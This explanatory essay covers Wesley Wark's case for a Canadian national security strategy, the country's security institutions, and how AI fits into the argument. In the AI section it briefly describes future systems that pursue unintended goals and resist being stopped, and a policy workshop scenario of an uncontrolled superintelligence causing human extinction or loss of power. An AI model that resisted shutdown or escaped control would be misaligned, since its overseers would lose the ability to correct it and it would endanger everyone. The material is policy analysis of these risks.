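# Wesley Wark's case for a Canadian national security strategy that covers AI and emerging technology

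## Who Wesley Wark is and what a national security strategy does

Wesley Wark is a Canadian historian of intelligence, meaning the secret information governments collect about threats and rivals and the judgements they draw from it. Since at least 2021 he has argued publicly that Canada needs an up-to-date national security strategy. Such a strategy is a public document that names a country's interests and the main threats to them, and sets out how all government departments will respond. Canada issued one in April 2004 and did not issue another until October 2026. Wark's case, including his views on AI and other new technologies, is largely about what the government did not do between those dates.

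### Wark's career

Wark taught at the University of Toronto from 1988 to 2013, after posts at the London School of Economics, McGill and Calgary, according to his profile at the Balsillie School of International Affairs, a graduate school in Waterloo, Ontario. He wrote *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985), on British intelligence and Nazi Germany, and edited *Secret Intelligence*, a reader whose second edition came out in 2019.

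He has also spent years advising the federal government. From 2005 to 2009 he sat on the Prime Minister's Advisory Council on National Security, a panel of outsiders who gave the government confidential advice. He advised the head of the border agency from 2006 to 2010, and the Minister of Public Safety, on national security policy and legislation, from 2015 to 2019. Later he wrote a research paper on intelligence for the Public Order Emergency Commission, the inquiry into the government's use of emergency powers against the convoy protests of 2022. He therefore knows the system he criticizes and is not entirely an outsider to it, since he was advising a minister during some of the years when Canada had no current strategy.

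His main post now is senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo. He co-directed its project on a Canadian national security strategy, which led to Shull and Wark's *Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy* (2021). Policy Options, a public affairs magazine that publishes his work, lists the CIGI post and a fellowship at the Balsillie School, but no current university chair.

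Wark publishes much of his recent writing in a free Substack newsletter. Reletter's directory entry, *Wesley Wark's National Security and Intelligence Newsletter*, lists 304 issues. Moore (2026), a fellow historian, wrote in *Who knew Greenland was going to make history?* that Wark posts "frequently and perceptively" and has better information than most. Reporters use the newsletter as a source. When the government reorganized its top security posts in March 2026, journalists quoted from it a statement by Vincent Rigby, a former security adviser to the prime minister.

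### What a strategy is, and what it is not

Ottawa does not use these words consistently. It called its 2004 document a "policy" and the Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026) a "plan", although Prime Minister Mark Carney also calls the latter "the Strategy" in his foreword. Both are national security strategies in the sense above, because in both the government starts from national interests and addresses every department at once.

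In a threat assessment, analysts use intelligence to judge which dangers a country faces and how serious each one is. They weigh both the probability of a threat and its likely consequences, according to the Privy Council Office's *Securing an Open Society* (2004), so an unlikely catastrophe can rank alongside a common but minor threat. The assessment informs a national security strategy but does not set policy.

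A defence policy is narrower than a national security strategy. It sets out the armed forces' missions and the equipment and people they will get. The defence scholar Philippe Lagassé describes the 2026 Plan as a "chapeau document" that sits above five more detailed policies, including defence. Lagassé (2026) argues in *Defence in the National Security Plan* that, by naming the defence industry as a national priority, the Plan directs departments other than National Defence to help build that industry, which a defence policy alone would struggle to do.

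Other strategies cover a single technology, such as AI or quantum computing, and mostly deal with research funding, skills, companies and rules for use.

To see how the four differ, suppose a provincial utility buys an AI system from a foreign company and lets it forecast demand and decide which power stations run.

Analysts writing a threat assessment would ask whether the company's home government could force it to hand over data or send a damaging update. They would estimate how likely that is, how many people would lose power, and for how long. They might conclude that a break-in by criminals is more likely. It would not be their job to decide whether the utility should keep the system.

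The officials behind an AI strategy might well take the opposite view, because they usually want Canadian organizations to adopt the technology and see a utility that saves fuel with it as a success. They might also provide some money for domestic suppliers or set a testing standard. Defence planners would care about the grid because bases and radars run on it, and a defence policy might commit them to backup power and to sending troops after a long blackout.

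All of that still leaves open whether Canada should let foreign AI run critical infrastructure, which countries it would accept such systems from, who pays if the domestic alternative costs more, and which minister answers for the decision. Different departments look after the different interests at stake, and a government is supposed to choose between those interests in its national security strategy. It may fail to, because a strategy can be so general that each department finds support in it for whatever it already wanted to do. Ottawa also does not own the grid, and the Privy Council Office noted in 2004 that private companies and other levels of government own most of Canada's critical infrastructure. Even a clear federal strategy would have to work through provinces, regulators and contracts.

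### Who does what in Ottawa

The same utility would bring in several federal bodies, each with a piece of the problem.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Its Canadian Centre for Cyber Security would look for weaknesses in the software and warn the utility about them. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) would take an interest in the company itself, since its job includes investigating espionage and foreign interference and advising the government on them, according to CSIS's *Espionage and Foreign Interference* (2018). Public Safety Canada is the policy department. According to its *Transition Binder* (2025), its national security branch has separate directorates for critical infrastructure, cyber security, security policy and operations, and an office that coordinates the federal response to foreign interference.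 National Defence runs the armed forces and has its own intelligence arm.

The Government of Canada's list of core intelligence organizations also includes the border agency, the centre that tracks suspicious financial transactions, and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. Ministers renew the intelligence priorities for all the core organizations every two years.

The Privy Council Office (PCO), the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, is responsible for making these bodies work together. The National Security and Intelligence Advisor (NSIA) has led that work, in a post that Prime Minister Paul Martin created in December 2003 under a slightly shorter title. As the PCO's *National Security and Intelligence* described the job before March 2026, the adviser briefed the prime minister, acted as secretary to the cabinet's National Security Council, and coordinated the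 foreign policy, defence and security community. Coordinating gives the adviser less power than commanding would, and Policy Options (2026) observed that the adviser's influence has typically peaked when a strong incumbent served an engaged prime minister at a dangerous time.

It is a little unclear who is now national security and intelligence adviser (NSIA). In March 2026 Carney sent the incumbent, Nathalie Drouin, to Paris as ambassador. He divided her responsibilities between David Morrison, who became his senior diplomatic and international affairs adviser, and Dominic Rochon, who became deputy secretary to the cabinet for national security and intelligence. Policy Options reported that the NSIA post no longer existed. About a week later the Privy Council Office (PCO) said that Morrison would also hold that post, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Questions linger about duties of incoming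 national security and intelligence adviser* (2026). But PCO's *National Security, Intelligence and International Affairs* gives only the two newer titles for the heads of its security branch, and in October Bronskill's *National security strategy to address array of threats coming soon* (2026) still introduced Morrison by his diplomatic title.

Wark first wrote that "the sudden erasure" of the role made no sense at such a moment. After PCO clarified, he told the Canadian Press that giving one person both the security and foreign policy files was "potentially dangerous", because intelligence sometimes conflicts with the policy a government wants to pursue, and somebody has to manage that friction. Some public servants liked the change. One senior official told Policy Options that it was meant to bring together intelligence scattered across half a dozen agencies and departments, and called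 it "a model worth trying".

### The 2004 policy and its fate

Deputy Prime Minister Anne McLellan tabled *Securing an Open Society* in Parliament on 27 April 2004. The Government of Canada (2004) called it the country's first comprehensive statement on national security. It responded to several shocks that Prime Minister Paul Martin named in his foreword: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the SARS outbreak, the 2003 blackout that hit Ontario and eight American states, and the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid weeks earlier. He also recalled the 329 people who died aboard Air India flight 182 in 1985. The policy also responded to the Auditor General's finding that the parts of the security system did not fit together.

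Martin's government named three interests: protecting Canadians at home and abroad, making sure Canada was not a base for threats to its allies, and contributing to international security. It listed eight threats, from terrorism and failed states to pandemics and organized crime, and organized its response in six areas:

- intelligence
- emergency planning and management
- public health emergencies
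- transportation security
- border security
- international security

New measures came to C$690 million, including C$167 million for intelligence, on top of more than C$8 billion Ottawa had committed in the previous few years.

Much of the policy was about building institutions. An Integrated Threat Assessment Centre, inside CSIS but serving the whole government, would bring together information that departments had been assessing separately. A Government Operations Centre would run around the clock during emergencies. Martin also promised an advisory council of outside experts, which Wark joined in 2005, and proposed a committee of parliamentarians to review security work.

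The policy treated technology mostly as a tool for checking who people are and as something to defend. The tools included facial recognition for passports, a modern fingerprint system for the federal police and better watch lists. On defence, the government called cyber-attacks "a growing concern", promised a task force to write a national cyber security strategy, and warned that foreign spies were after Canadian industrial secrets. Facial recognition is a form of AI, so in a sense the government of 2004 was already buying AI for security. But it could hardly have foreseen general-purpose AI that a hostile state, a criminal and a hospital can all rent from the same few foreign companies, or an economy that runs on those companies' computers. In nearly every chapter, the policy also assumed that the United States would be Canada's partner. Twenty-two years later, Carney's government listed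 frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, alongside great power rivalry and pandemics as a challenge Canada must withstand.

It would be unfair to hold that against the policy, which stated that a security framework must be "a continual work in progress" and that the system should adapt as new threats emerged. The policy needed successors, but no government wrote one for two decades.

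The work continued for about a year. In 2005 the Privy Council Office published *Securing an open society*, a progress report on what departments had done. In January 2006 Martin's Liberals lost an election to Stephen Harper's Conservatives. Harper at first kept the advisory council and appointed members to it, including Wark. His government later closed it over a summer, two years into the members' three-year terms, and The Canadian Press reported that it did so "quietly". The committee of parliamentarians was not created until 2017.

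It is harder to document why the follow-through weakened than to show that it did, but ordinary politics is probably part of the reason. The policy carried Martin's name and priorities, and no Canadian law obliged the next prime minister to renew it, whereas US law has required presidents to report a strategy to Congress since 1986. The history of the NSIA post suggests that coordination from the centre also depends heavily on the prime minister's attention, and attention to terrorism and pandemics faded in the years after the 2001 attacks and the 2003 SARS outbreak.

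The change of government only partly explains the delay, though. The Liberals returned to power in November 2015 and took almost eleven years to publish a replacement, longer than the Conservatives had gone without one.

### Wark's main interventions

- *Security, Intelligence and the Global Health Crisis*, as co-editor (2020)
- *Pandemic Warnings* (2021)
- *Reimagining a Canadian National Security Strategy*, with Aaron Shull (2021)
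- *Canada's national security transparency is velvet glove, no fist* (2022)
- *Two new global security doctrines in Canada and the U.S.* (2022)
- *Canada should craft its own national-security policy* (2025)

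## Why Wark says Canada needs a strategy and a public threat assessment

Wark makes his case most fully in the special report that he and Aaron Shull, CIGI's managing director, published in December 2021. The report came from a project that CIGI started in the fall of 2020, and ten thematic reports by other contributors accompanied it. More than 250 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society took part in the project, including senior federal officials, according to a 2022 memo to the prime minister in the Privy Council Office's *Correspondence from the Centre for International Governance Innovation* (2024). Because the 2021 report is joint work, Wark's own essays are a better guide to his personal views.

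### What Shull and Wark proposed

The two authors named five main threats: a world order altered by the rise of China, present and future pandemics, the security effects of climate change, technological change that nobody controls, and the undermining of Canada's economic security. They also proposed redefining national security as protecting Canada and its people from "major threats" to the country's democratic institutions, economy, social fabric, values, and interests. Under that definition, a threat can start anywhere in the world and need not come from an enemy.

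Shull and Wark wanted the government to begin with a full review of its security capabilities and laws. The review would produce a published strategy describing current and expected threats and setting objectives. It would also offer options for governing security differently, with stronger leadership and more coordination from the centre. Alongside it they recommended:

- a cabinet committee on national security, chaired by the prime minister
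- a National Security Council to bring information together for senior decision-makers
- a coordinating role for the NSIA, written into law
- expert advisory councils on a range of security issues

Five months later a second group reached much the same conclusions. Vincent Rigby, the former NSIA, and Thomas Juneau directed a task force that included other former advisers, former heads of CSIS and former deputy ministers. Their report, *A National Security Strategy for the 2020s* (University of Ottawa, 2022), called for a public review, a new strategy, a cabinet-level body under the prime minister and a review of the NSIA's role and resources. The Privy Council Office told the prime minister that the overlap suggested "a certain consensus" among experts.

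That supports Wark's case, though less strongly than two fully separate findings would, because both groups drew on current or former senior officials. People who have spent their careers trying to coordinate a system from the centre tend to think the centre should be stronger.

### The argument, reconstructed

Wark makes his case across reports, essays and columns, and not as a formal argument. Reconstructed from them, it has roughly four premises:

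1. The threats to Canada have outgrown the 2004 policy.
2. Departments cannot set common priorities without a shared document.
3. Canadians have to know what the threats are before they will accept the costs of meeting them.
4. Canada cannot borrow an ally's strategy.

Conclusion: Ottawa should write its own national security strategy and publish it, along with an assessment of the threats.

The case for a public threat assessment rests almost entirely on Wark's claim about public consent, because only that claim requires Ottawa to publish anything. A secret cabinet paper could update the 2004 policy, coordinate the departments and be distinctly Canadian.

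### How wide a list of threats can be

Few people now dispute that the 2004 policy is out of date. Carney concedes this in his foreword to the 2026 Plan, writing that "today's world demands a new plan". The 2004 policy already listed pandemics as a threat, so the change since then is partly one of degree.

The dispute is over how broadly to define national security. If it includes climate, disease, technology and the economy, it is hard to see what it excludes, and a strategy that covers everything may have no priorities. The University of Ottawa task force, which agreed with Shull and Wark on much else, warned that a definition wide enough for every current threat risks becoming meaningless and leads to "national security imperialism", in which security drives government policy instead of being one consideration among several. It also urged care because the federal government can invoke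 extraordinary and intrusive powers when it labels something a national security matter.

Kent Roach gave a similar warning in *Ensuring Democracy while Protecting Canadian National Security*, the first of the CIGI project's thematic reports. He advised against "securitizing" policies on migration, discrimination and social cohesion. He argued that these policies are good in themselves, and that giving police and security agencies a leading role in them could do harm because migrants and disadvantaged Canadians may fear or misunderstand those agencies. Shull and Wark's definition includes the "social fabric", the area Roach was worried about.

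Their definition includes the word "major" as a filter, but an official couldn't tell from that word alone where to draw the line. The Ottawa task force set a better test by reserving the label for threats on a scale that demands a national response. A successful attack on the country's main financial institutions would meet that test, but a hacked home computer would not. COVID-19 met it only later, as the economic and political effects grew.

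A threshold of that kind determines which threats get onto the list but does not rank them, and a government with limited money needs a ranking. Analysts would have to provide it in a threat assessment, which is probably the best reason for wanting both documents and not just a strategy.

Ottawa has published an unranked list before. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Intelligence Priorities* (2024) covers climate change and the security of global health, food, water and biodiversity, and states that naming something as a priority does not indicate how much intelligence effort it will get. The 2026 Plan is more mixed. Lagassé points out that it does not define its two central ideas, strategic autonomy and national resilience, though he thinks this makes them adaptable and not empty. Lloyd Axworthy, a former foreign minister, complains in *Fortress Canada is Not Security Policy* (2026) that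 climate change and pandemics appear only once each, which he thinks is the wrong order of importance. The Plan does have an order, though, so a government can start from a broad idea of security and still put some things well ahead of others.

### Whether departments can manage without one

The most concrete argument for a shared document concerns defence purchases. In *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy Needs a National Security Strategy*, Lynch and Deegan (2026) asked how Canada could work out what equipment and forces it needs before it had decided on its security priorities, such as how much the Arctic should count and which countries are its strategic allies. Kevin Lynch once ran the federal public service as Clerk of the Privy Council, so he knows how such decisions get made. He and Paul Deegan cite the Parliamentary Budget Officer's projection that yearly defence spending will rise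 from just over C$60 billion to C$160 billion by 2035.

An article in Policy Options (2025) made the same point about the far north, for which Canada had no public whole-of-government threat assessment. It argued that Canada should base its priorities, procurement and diplomacy on a judgement about who might act against the country, how and where.

The Arctic shows how much Canada's defence spending depends on that judgement. If the main danger there is a Russian missile or bomber, Canada would want long-range radar and fighter jets tied closely into NORAD, the joint Canadian-American air defence command. If the main danger is an American attempt to control the Northwest Passage, whose legal status the two countries have never agreed on, close ties to the American military become part of the problem, and money should go to submarines, armed icebreakers and sensors that Canada controls itself.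 In his 2025 essay *How to Save Canada*, Wark criticized the 2024 defence policy because it treated Russia and China as the main sources of threat and left out the United States. Some purchases would make sense either way, but submarines take so long to buy that a wrong guess is expensive.

Still, governments can act without a strategy, and Ottawa often has, as several examples in Wark's essay show. In 2008 the Harper government blocked the sale of a Canadian space company to an American buyer. It later tightened the rules on foreign investment after a Chinese company bought Nexen, an oil sands producer. Trudeau's ministers restricted takeovers of critical minerals firms in 2022 and again in 2024. In June 2025 Carney committed Canada to NATO's spending target, more than a year before his government had a strategy to publish. In *Canada has a new plan...for a plan for national security*, former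 CSIS analyst Phil Gurski (2026) asks what good a plan is when the country needs action now.

*Prepared*, the CIGI project's thematic report on intelligence, replies to this that an incremental approach "cannot mobilize Canadians" to anticipate dangers and drive change. That is more of an assertion than an argument. Wark's account of foreign investment provides a better argument, although he does not present it as a reply. In 2023–24 Americans made 618 direct investments in Canada, far more than investors from any other country. Yet of the fifteen acquisitions that officials scrutinized, eight had ties to China and one came from the United States. Officials had built the screening around one assumption about where danger came from, and each later measure kept it. Writing a strategy would at least have forced someone to state that assumption and defend it.

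So "cannot" is too strong in the second premise. Departments can set priorities separately, and a minister can sometimes fix a bad assumption with a single directive. But without a common document, departments have no regular occasion to compare their priorities and give some of them up.

Another worry is that strategies lapse. Da Mota (2026), in *Canada's National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, writes that the 2004 policy "largely fell flat" once Harper replaced Martin. A prime minister may see little reason to spend a year on a document that the next one will ignore. One answer is that institutions can outlast the document that announced them. California Insider lists several bodies from the 2004 policy that endured, including the Public Health Agency of Canada, the Government Operations Centre and the threat assessment centre, which the Harper government renamed and narrowed to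 terrorism.

On this evidence, Shull and Wark were right to recommend so much government machinery, and especially to recommend setting out the NSIA's role in law. Carney rearranged that role on his own authority in March 2026, and he would probably have had to go to Parliament first if it had been set out in a statute. But no law can make a prime minister take an interest in national security, and the Ottawa task force wrote that a strategy by itself "is meaningless unless politicians pay more deliberate attention".

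### Telling the public

Wark has long argued that citizens should hear about threats. In an older Maclean's column about Parliament's access to security information, he called Parliament, at least in theory, "an important channel for public education" on security. In 2021 he and Shull wanted Canada to respond to threats in "an environment of informed public understanding". By 2025 he had tied the idea to money, writing in *How to Save Canada* that defending Canada against American pressure "will cost us, dearly" and would need the country's support.

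The Ottawa task force said in 2022 that its main recommendations would not require large new spending. Defence spending has since risen. Lynch and Deegan observe that the increase has so far cost Canadians little except more public debt, but they expect tax increases, spending cuts or both. If Canadians have to accept these, they will want to know why.

Recent history counts somewhat against the premise, because Carney made his NATO commitment without a current strategy or a full public threat assessment. Trump's talk of making Canada the fifty-first state had probably already persuaded Canadians. But borrowing the money was easier than raising taxes or cutting services will be, and nobody yet knows whether public support will last once that happens.

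The most specific proposals for a public threat assessment come from people other than Wark. In parliamentary committee testimony on openparliament.ca, Shull suggested tabling a threat assessment in Parliament every year and holding a yearly discussion of intelligence priorities. Stephanie Carvin, a security scholar, asked for annual reports modelled on the American intelligence agencies' worldwide threat assessment. In her testimony, also on openparliament.ca, she said that Canada's only threat report drawing on several agencies dealt with terrorism alone, and that the latest edition appeared to be late.

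The obvious objection to a candid public assessment is that it could expose intelligence. A precise judgement can show a rival what Canada knows, what it has missed, and sometimes how it got its information. *Emerging Security Challenges for Canada in the Coming Decade*, a CIGI thematic report, offers a partial answer when it says that the national security framework "does not belong to the security agencies" but to all Canadians. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the risk to intelligence sources.

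A better answer is that officials can evidently publish general judgements, and some quite specific ones, while keeping their methods secret. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), whose members see classified material, published a threat assessment in 2018 and updated it in its *2020 Annual Report*. Wark gives another example in *How to Save Canada*, where federal officials disclosed an operation on the Chinese platform WeChat that aimed to shape how Chinese-speaking Canadians saw Carney. In Wark's view, such disclosures both warn the perpetrator and inform the public. Publishing is harder when the judgement itself would offend a country that Canada depends on.

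### From learning from Washington to watching it

In 2021 Shull and Wark called for a "sovereign, made-in-Canada response". At the time, Canada could have such a response and still agree with the United States about most things.

Wark himself largely agreed. In October 2022 the Biden administration released its national security strategy, a day after Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's deputy prime minister, set out her view of the world in a speech in Washington. Wark compared the two in *Two new global security doctrines in Canada and the U.S.* (Policy Options, 2022). If Freeland's ideas became the foundation of Canadian policy, he wrote, they would have much in common with Biden's approach, "and that will benefit Canada". He thought the American aim of competing "responsibly" with China sounded "more attuned to the times" than the Canadian outlook, which he found still fond of a bygone era.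 But he was uncertain whether the United States could heal its democratic divisions.

Five months earlier, the Ottawa task force had been more worried. Its members pointed to American conservative politicians and media who openly supported the convoy protests, and to ties between far-right extremists in the two countries. They thought this threat was awkward for Canada's agencies because it came from the country that was also by far their greatest source of intelligence.

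Wark changed his position sharply in 2025, after Trump returned to office and began talking about annexation. In *How to Save Canada* he wrote that the threat to Canadian sovereignty now came from "our closest neighbour and long-time friend". He described the early stages of hybrid warfare, or coercion short of open war, in which he included tariffs, disinformation and the buying up of weakened Canadian companies. He did not expect an invasion. He therefore proposed that Canada trust American intelligence less, collect more of its own, build closer ties with European services and acquire its own spy satellites. He also proposed that it study the United States itself, including profiles of the people around Trump.

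The former officials Wark interviewed did not all agree about the United States. Rigby called the American actions "the acts of a hostile state". Jody Thomas, another former NSIA, wanted to protect the intelligence relationship and said that professionals on both sides would not willingly harm the other country. Wark hoped she was right but did not want to depend on it.

The Trump administration's own strategy, released on 4 December 2025, hardened his view. Wark (2025), in *Trump's Terrifying New Security Doctrine Turns Allies into Targets*, called it "not the doctrine of an ally". The document barely mentions Canada, so he inferred the threat, partly by analogy. He argued that the White House had attacked European governments as elitist and undemocratic, and that Canada could be next because its government resembles them. This analogy is plausible but loose. The passages on the western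 hemisphere support his case better. In them, the administration orders its agencies to identify "strategic points and resources" in the region for protection and joint development, and Canada has plenty of such points and resources.

A week later, Wark stated his conclusion in a Globe and Mail article headlined "Canada should craft its own national-security policy". He acknowledged that Ottawa faced a dilemma, with trade talks broken down, the continental free trade agreement in doubt and an unpredictable US president. In *Why Canada Needs to Walk Away from NORAD*, Wark (2026) went further. He argued that defence integration with the United States now threatened Canadian sovereignty and that Canada should align itself with NATO's defence strategies instead, although the American relationship would remain essential.

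This makes the fourth premise much stronger, because a country can hardly adapt a strategy written by a government it fears. The change is also a little awkward for the 2021 report, which treated China as central to how the world had changed. If Ottawa had adopted a strategy along those lines in 2022, it would have needed rewriting within about three years. In *Defining Canada's threat landscape*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Engelke, Matchett and Wong (2025) concluded that Canada needs a whole-of-government strategy every year. That may be too often for a document meant to guide purchases that last decades. A yearly threat assessment with a less frequent strategy, closer to what Shull suggested to Parliament, would be easier to sustain.

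A public assessment that named the United States as a threat could damage Canada's trade talks and the flow of intelligence. Wark responded in *How to Save Canada*, "No appeasement policy, please." He wrote that if public warnings about disinformation someday had to name Trump or his allies, "so be it". He added that Canada's preparations would still be useful if the United States came to its senses, because they would make Canada a more capable partner. He also thought Canada could study its neighbour without secret methods, using open sources, diplomatic reports and liaison officers inside American agencies.

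This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the danger, but a weaker one to an official who accepts it and would prefer to prepare quietly. Those liaison officers work in American buildings with American permission, and Washington could send them home. If more of the danger comes from the United States, Canadians have a greater need to hear about it, but their government also risks more by telling them. Carney takes one approach to this problem in his foreword to the 2026 Plan, where he writes that Canada's "deep integration with other countries" has become a vulnerability but does not name the United States.

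## How AI and emerging technology fit into the argument

Web searches turn up no statement by Wark specifically about AI, though it looks like an obvious subject for him because Canada depends on American companies for much of its AI. He may well have discussed it in his newsletter or before a parliamentary committee, and the lack of search results isn't evidence that he thinks AI is unimportant. For now, the best guide to his position is his writing on related subjects and the report he wrote with Shull about a year before ChatGPT came out.

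### What Wark has written about technology

The nearest thing to a piece on AI is Wark's (2025) article on cyber security, *Canada Fighting “Billions” of Attacks a Day, Cyber Agency Says*, published on 26 November 2025. In it, he called CSE's annual reports "unexpectedly good reading", described how the agency shut down a ransomware threat to a Canadian industrial sector within forty-eight hours in 2024, and noted that the public sees little of its most critical work.

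Two of Wark's other pieces from 2025 bear on technology less directly. A February issue of his newsletter, listed on Reletter, was about Trump's interest in Canada's critical minerals. *How to Save Canada* calls for Canadian spy satellites. Both are about what Canada controls, what it could lose to the United States, and what it has to get from the United States. The same questions apply to AI.

The joint report of December 2021 covers technology more directly. CIGI's summary of the report names "uncontrolled technological change" as one of the main threats to Canada. Shull and Wark also wanted the national security system to work better with Canadian technology innovators, so that officials would understand what new technologies meant and how to use them. They treated this as part of building "sovereign" capacity, the ability to act without relying on other countries.

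The two positions are compatible if the main problem is that officials don't understand the technology. They can hardly control what they don't understand, and most of the people who do understand it work in companies and universities. The positions are harder to reconcile when a Canadian company wants to sell something risky, because one department could cite the report to justify restricting the product and another to justify subsidizing it.

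### The project's technology report

Daniel Araya and colleagues discuss technology in more detail in *Emerging Technologies, Game Changers and the Impact on National Security*, one of the CIGI project's thematic reports. The project's co-directors did not necessarily agree with the report's proposals.

Araya and colleagues started from data, because AI and most other emerging technologies depend on it. Canadian governments and companies increasingly keep their data in the cloud, where the big providers are foreign, and Araya and colleagues called this reliance a threat to national security. They wanted Canadian alternatives for sensitive data, including satellite communications, and a public data infrastructure to go with them, but they did not want to force all data to stay in Canada. They left open whether Ottawa should build up Canadian equivalents of the big foreign providers or change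 the rules so that smaller firms could compete.

Their other large proposal was a Canadian advanced research agency, or CARPA, which the Liberals had promised in their election platform. It would bring government and industry together on high-impact technologies, much as DARPA does for the American military. In support, Araya and colleagues wrote that Canada's cyber industry exported more than C$1 billion a year, yet the federal government bought about 90 percent of its cyber technology from large foreign suppliers. The 90 percent figure dates from 2019 and comes from the Canadian defence industry's association, whose members would gain if Ottawa bought more at home. It covers cyber security products, so it is at best a rough indication of how much Canada depends on foreign AI.

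A sovereign cloud would help with concerns about foreign companies holding Canadian data, but it would do less about the equipment inside the data centre. The 2025 federal budget committed C$926 million to "sovereign AI" computing, but Policy Options (2026) pointed out that American export-control law governs the chips it will run on. Araya and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote that Canada would have to consider the security of every layer of technology its data depends on. Securing every layer is much harder than building data centres, and probably no country of Canada's size can do all of it alone.

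Da Mota (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Policy Forum*. He thinks that treating sovereignty as a matter of chips and data centres "mistakes ownership for control". He argues that an adversary could do enough harm by making Canadians distrust their own knowledge, and that more Canadian computing power would not prevent this. He wants Ottawa to set the terms on which public institutions adopt AI and to make sure that people can still check its output. Shull and Wark made a similar point in 2021, when they tied sovereign capacity to how officials make decisions as well as to Canadian technology.

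### Four meanings of "AI is a security issue"

People who call AI a national security matter can mean at least four things:

- Adversaries use it. Criminals and hostile states can use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, and perhaps for help with biological weapons.
- Canada's own agencies use it. CSIS planned a pilot project in early 2026 to assess AI tools for transcription and translation, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which reviews the agencies' conduct, is studying how they use and govern AI.
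- Canada depends on foreign suppliers for it. A company or its home government could cut off access, change the terms or look at the data.
- Nobody may be able to control it. Future systems could pursue goals that their makers did not intend and resist attempts to stop them.

These are worth separating because a remedy for one can make another worse. If CSIS uses the best model on the market, that model will probably be American, and Canada will become more dependent on the United States. If CSIS insists on a Canadian model, its analysts may end up with worse tools than the people they are tracking. The agencies' own use of AI also raises a question of rights. Araya and colleagues noted that national security systems were exempt from a federal directive on making automated decisions interpretable, even though a wrong decision by such a system can seriously harm someone.

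Dependence is the AI issue closest to Wark's published concerns. His argument about American power applies to AI almost without change, although he seems not to have made the connection explicitly. He has written about adversaries' cyberattacks and disinformation but has not clearly stated what AI adds to them. The only passage that bears on the agencies' own use of AI is one he co-wrote in 2021 about understanding the uses of new technologies.

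In a 2021 report, "uncontrolled technological change" more likely meant technology changing faster than governments could regulate it than machines escaping human control. A strategy drawn only from Wark's known writing could therefore leave out that second risk. Balkan Devlen, another contributor to the same *Policy Forum*, criticizes the federal AI strategy of June 2026 for much the same omission, because its idea of exposure "stops at data centres and supply chains".

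### The scenarios workshop

CIGI has studied loss of control in some depth in a separate project from Wark's. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop that CIGI and the PCO held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what others said but not who said it.

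The organizers built their scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. They considered five possible paths for the growth of its capabilities, from a stall to an explosion. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably, and the frontier could have many developers, two, or only one. The organizers picked five of the 30 possible combinations. The last three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.

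| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable and in wide use | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and states |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, with a few key abilities missing | Arms races, failures of critical systems, people gradually losing their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between their owners |
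| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction or permanent loss of power |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must start preparing now for all of these, including the possibility of superintelligence within five years. They argued that even a five percent chance would be too serious to ignore. They proposed "no regrets" measures that would be useful in most futures, such as hardening digital systems, reporting AI incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They also proposed "necessary bets" that might matter in only one future, such as an enforceable international moratorium on superintelligence. They recommended working on both at once, rather than holding the bets in reserve as a government normally would, because the warning might come too late. Participants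 noticed a gap here too, and asked for an early-warning system with measurable thresholds and a planned response to each.

The workshop is weak evidence about how likely its scenarios are. The organizers deliberately favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They thought human control of a superintelligence "highly unlikely" but included it because some companies are aiming for it. An analyst writing a threat assessment would have to estimate the probabilities that the workshop set aside. But events since then have made the exercise look less far-fetched. In the Precarious Precipice scenario, AI agents in 2030 can complete tasks that take a human expert several hours or days, and by late 2026 the leading models were often completing software tasks of that length.

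Some participants who discussed a Chinese superintelligence called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several described the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When a change in the alliance came up, some suggested that Canada could only hope to be on America's "good side". These views of the United States are awkward because Trump had by then been talking about annexing Canada for months. Wark would probably have had most to add here, because he was arguing that same year that Canada had to study the United States as a possible threat.

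### Planning for models that others build

Canada builds none of the most capable AI models and is unlikely to start. Devlen argues in *Policy Forum* that this gives it every reason to shape the rules for such systems while it still can. He writes that treating it as a reason not to plan for them "has the logic backwards".

That gives Canada a motive but not much influence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota accept that avoiding the worst outcomes will probably take cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, and Canada isn't one of them. They suggest that other countries prepare the foundations of agreements that the AI powers could join later. This might work, but Washington and Beijing could ignore that preparatory work.

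Canada can protect its critical systems, negotiate access to foreign models and decide which minister is in charge without training a model of its own. Ottawa already plans for viruses and blackouts that start in other countries, and an attack on a hospital using AI does much the same harm wherever the model was built. Devlen also points out that most of the dangers he lists, including malicious misuse and war between great powers, could arrive before AI surpasses human intelligence.

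The objection still has some force in the most extreme case. In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's scenarios, anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. A Canadian plan for what to do once someone has that control would help very little. It makes more sense for Canada to focus on the years before then, and mostly on measures that would be useful anyway.

### Canada and Claude Mythos

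In spring 2026 Ottawa had to respond to a foreign AI model. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the company warned of severe consequences for public safety and national security if it made the model widely available. It instead shared the model with selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

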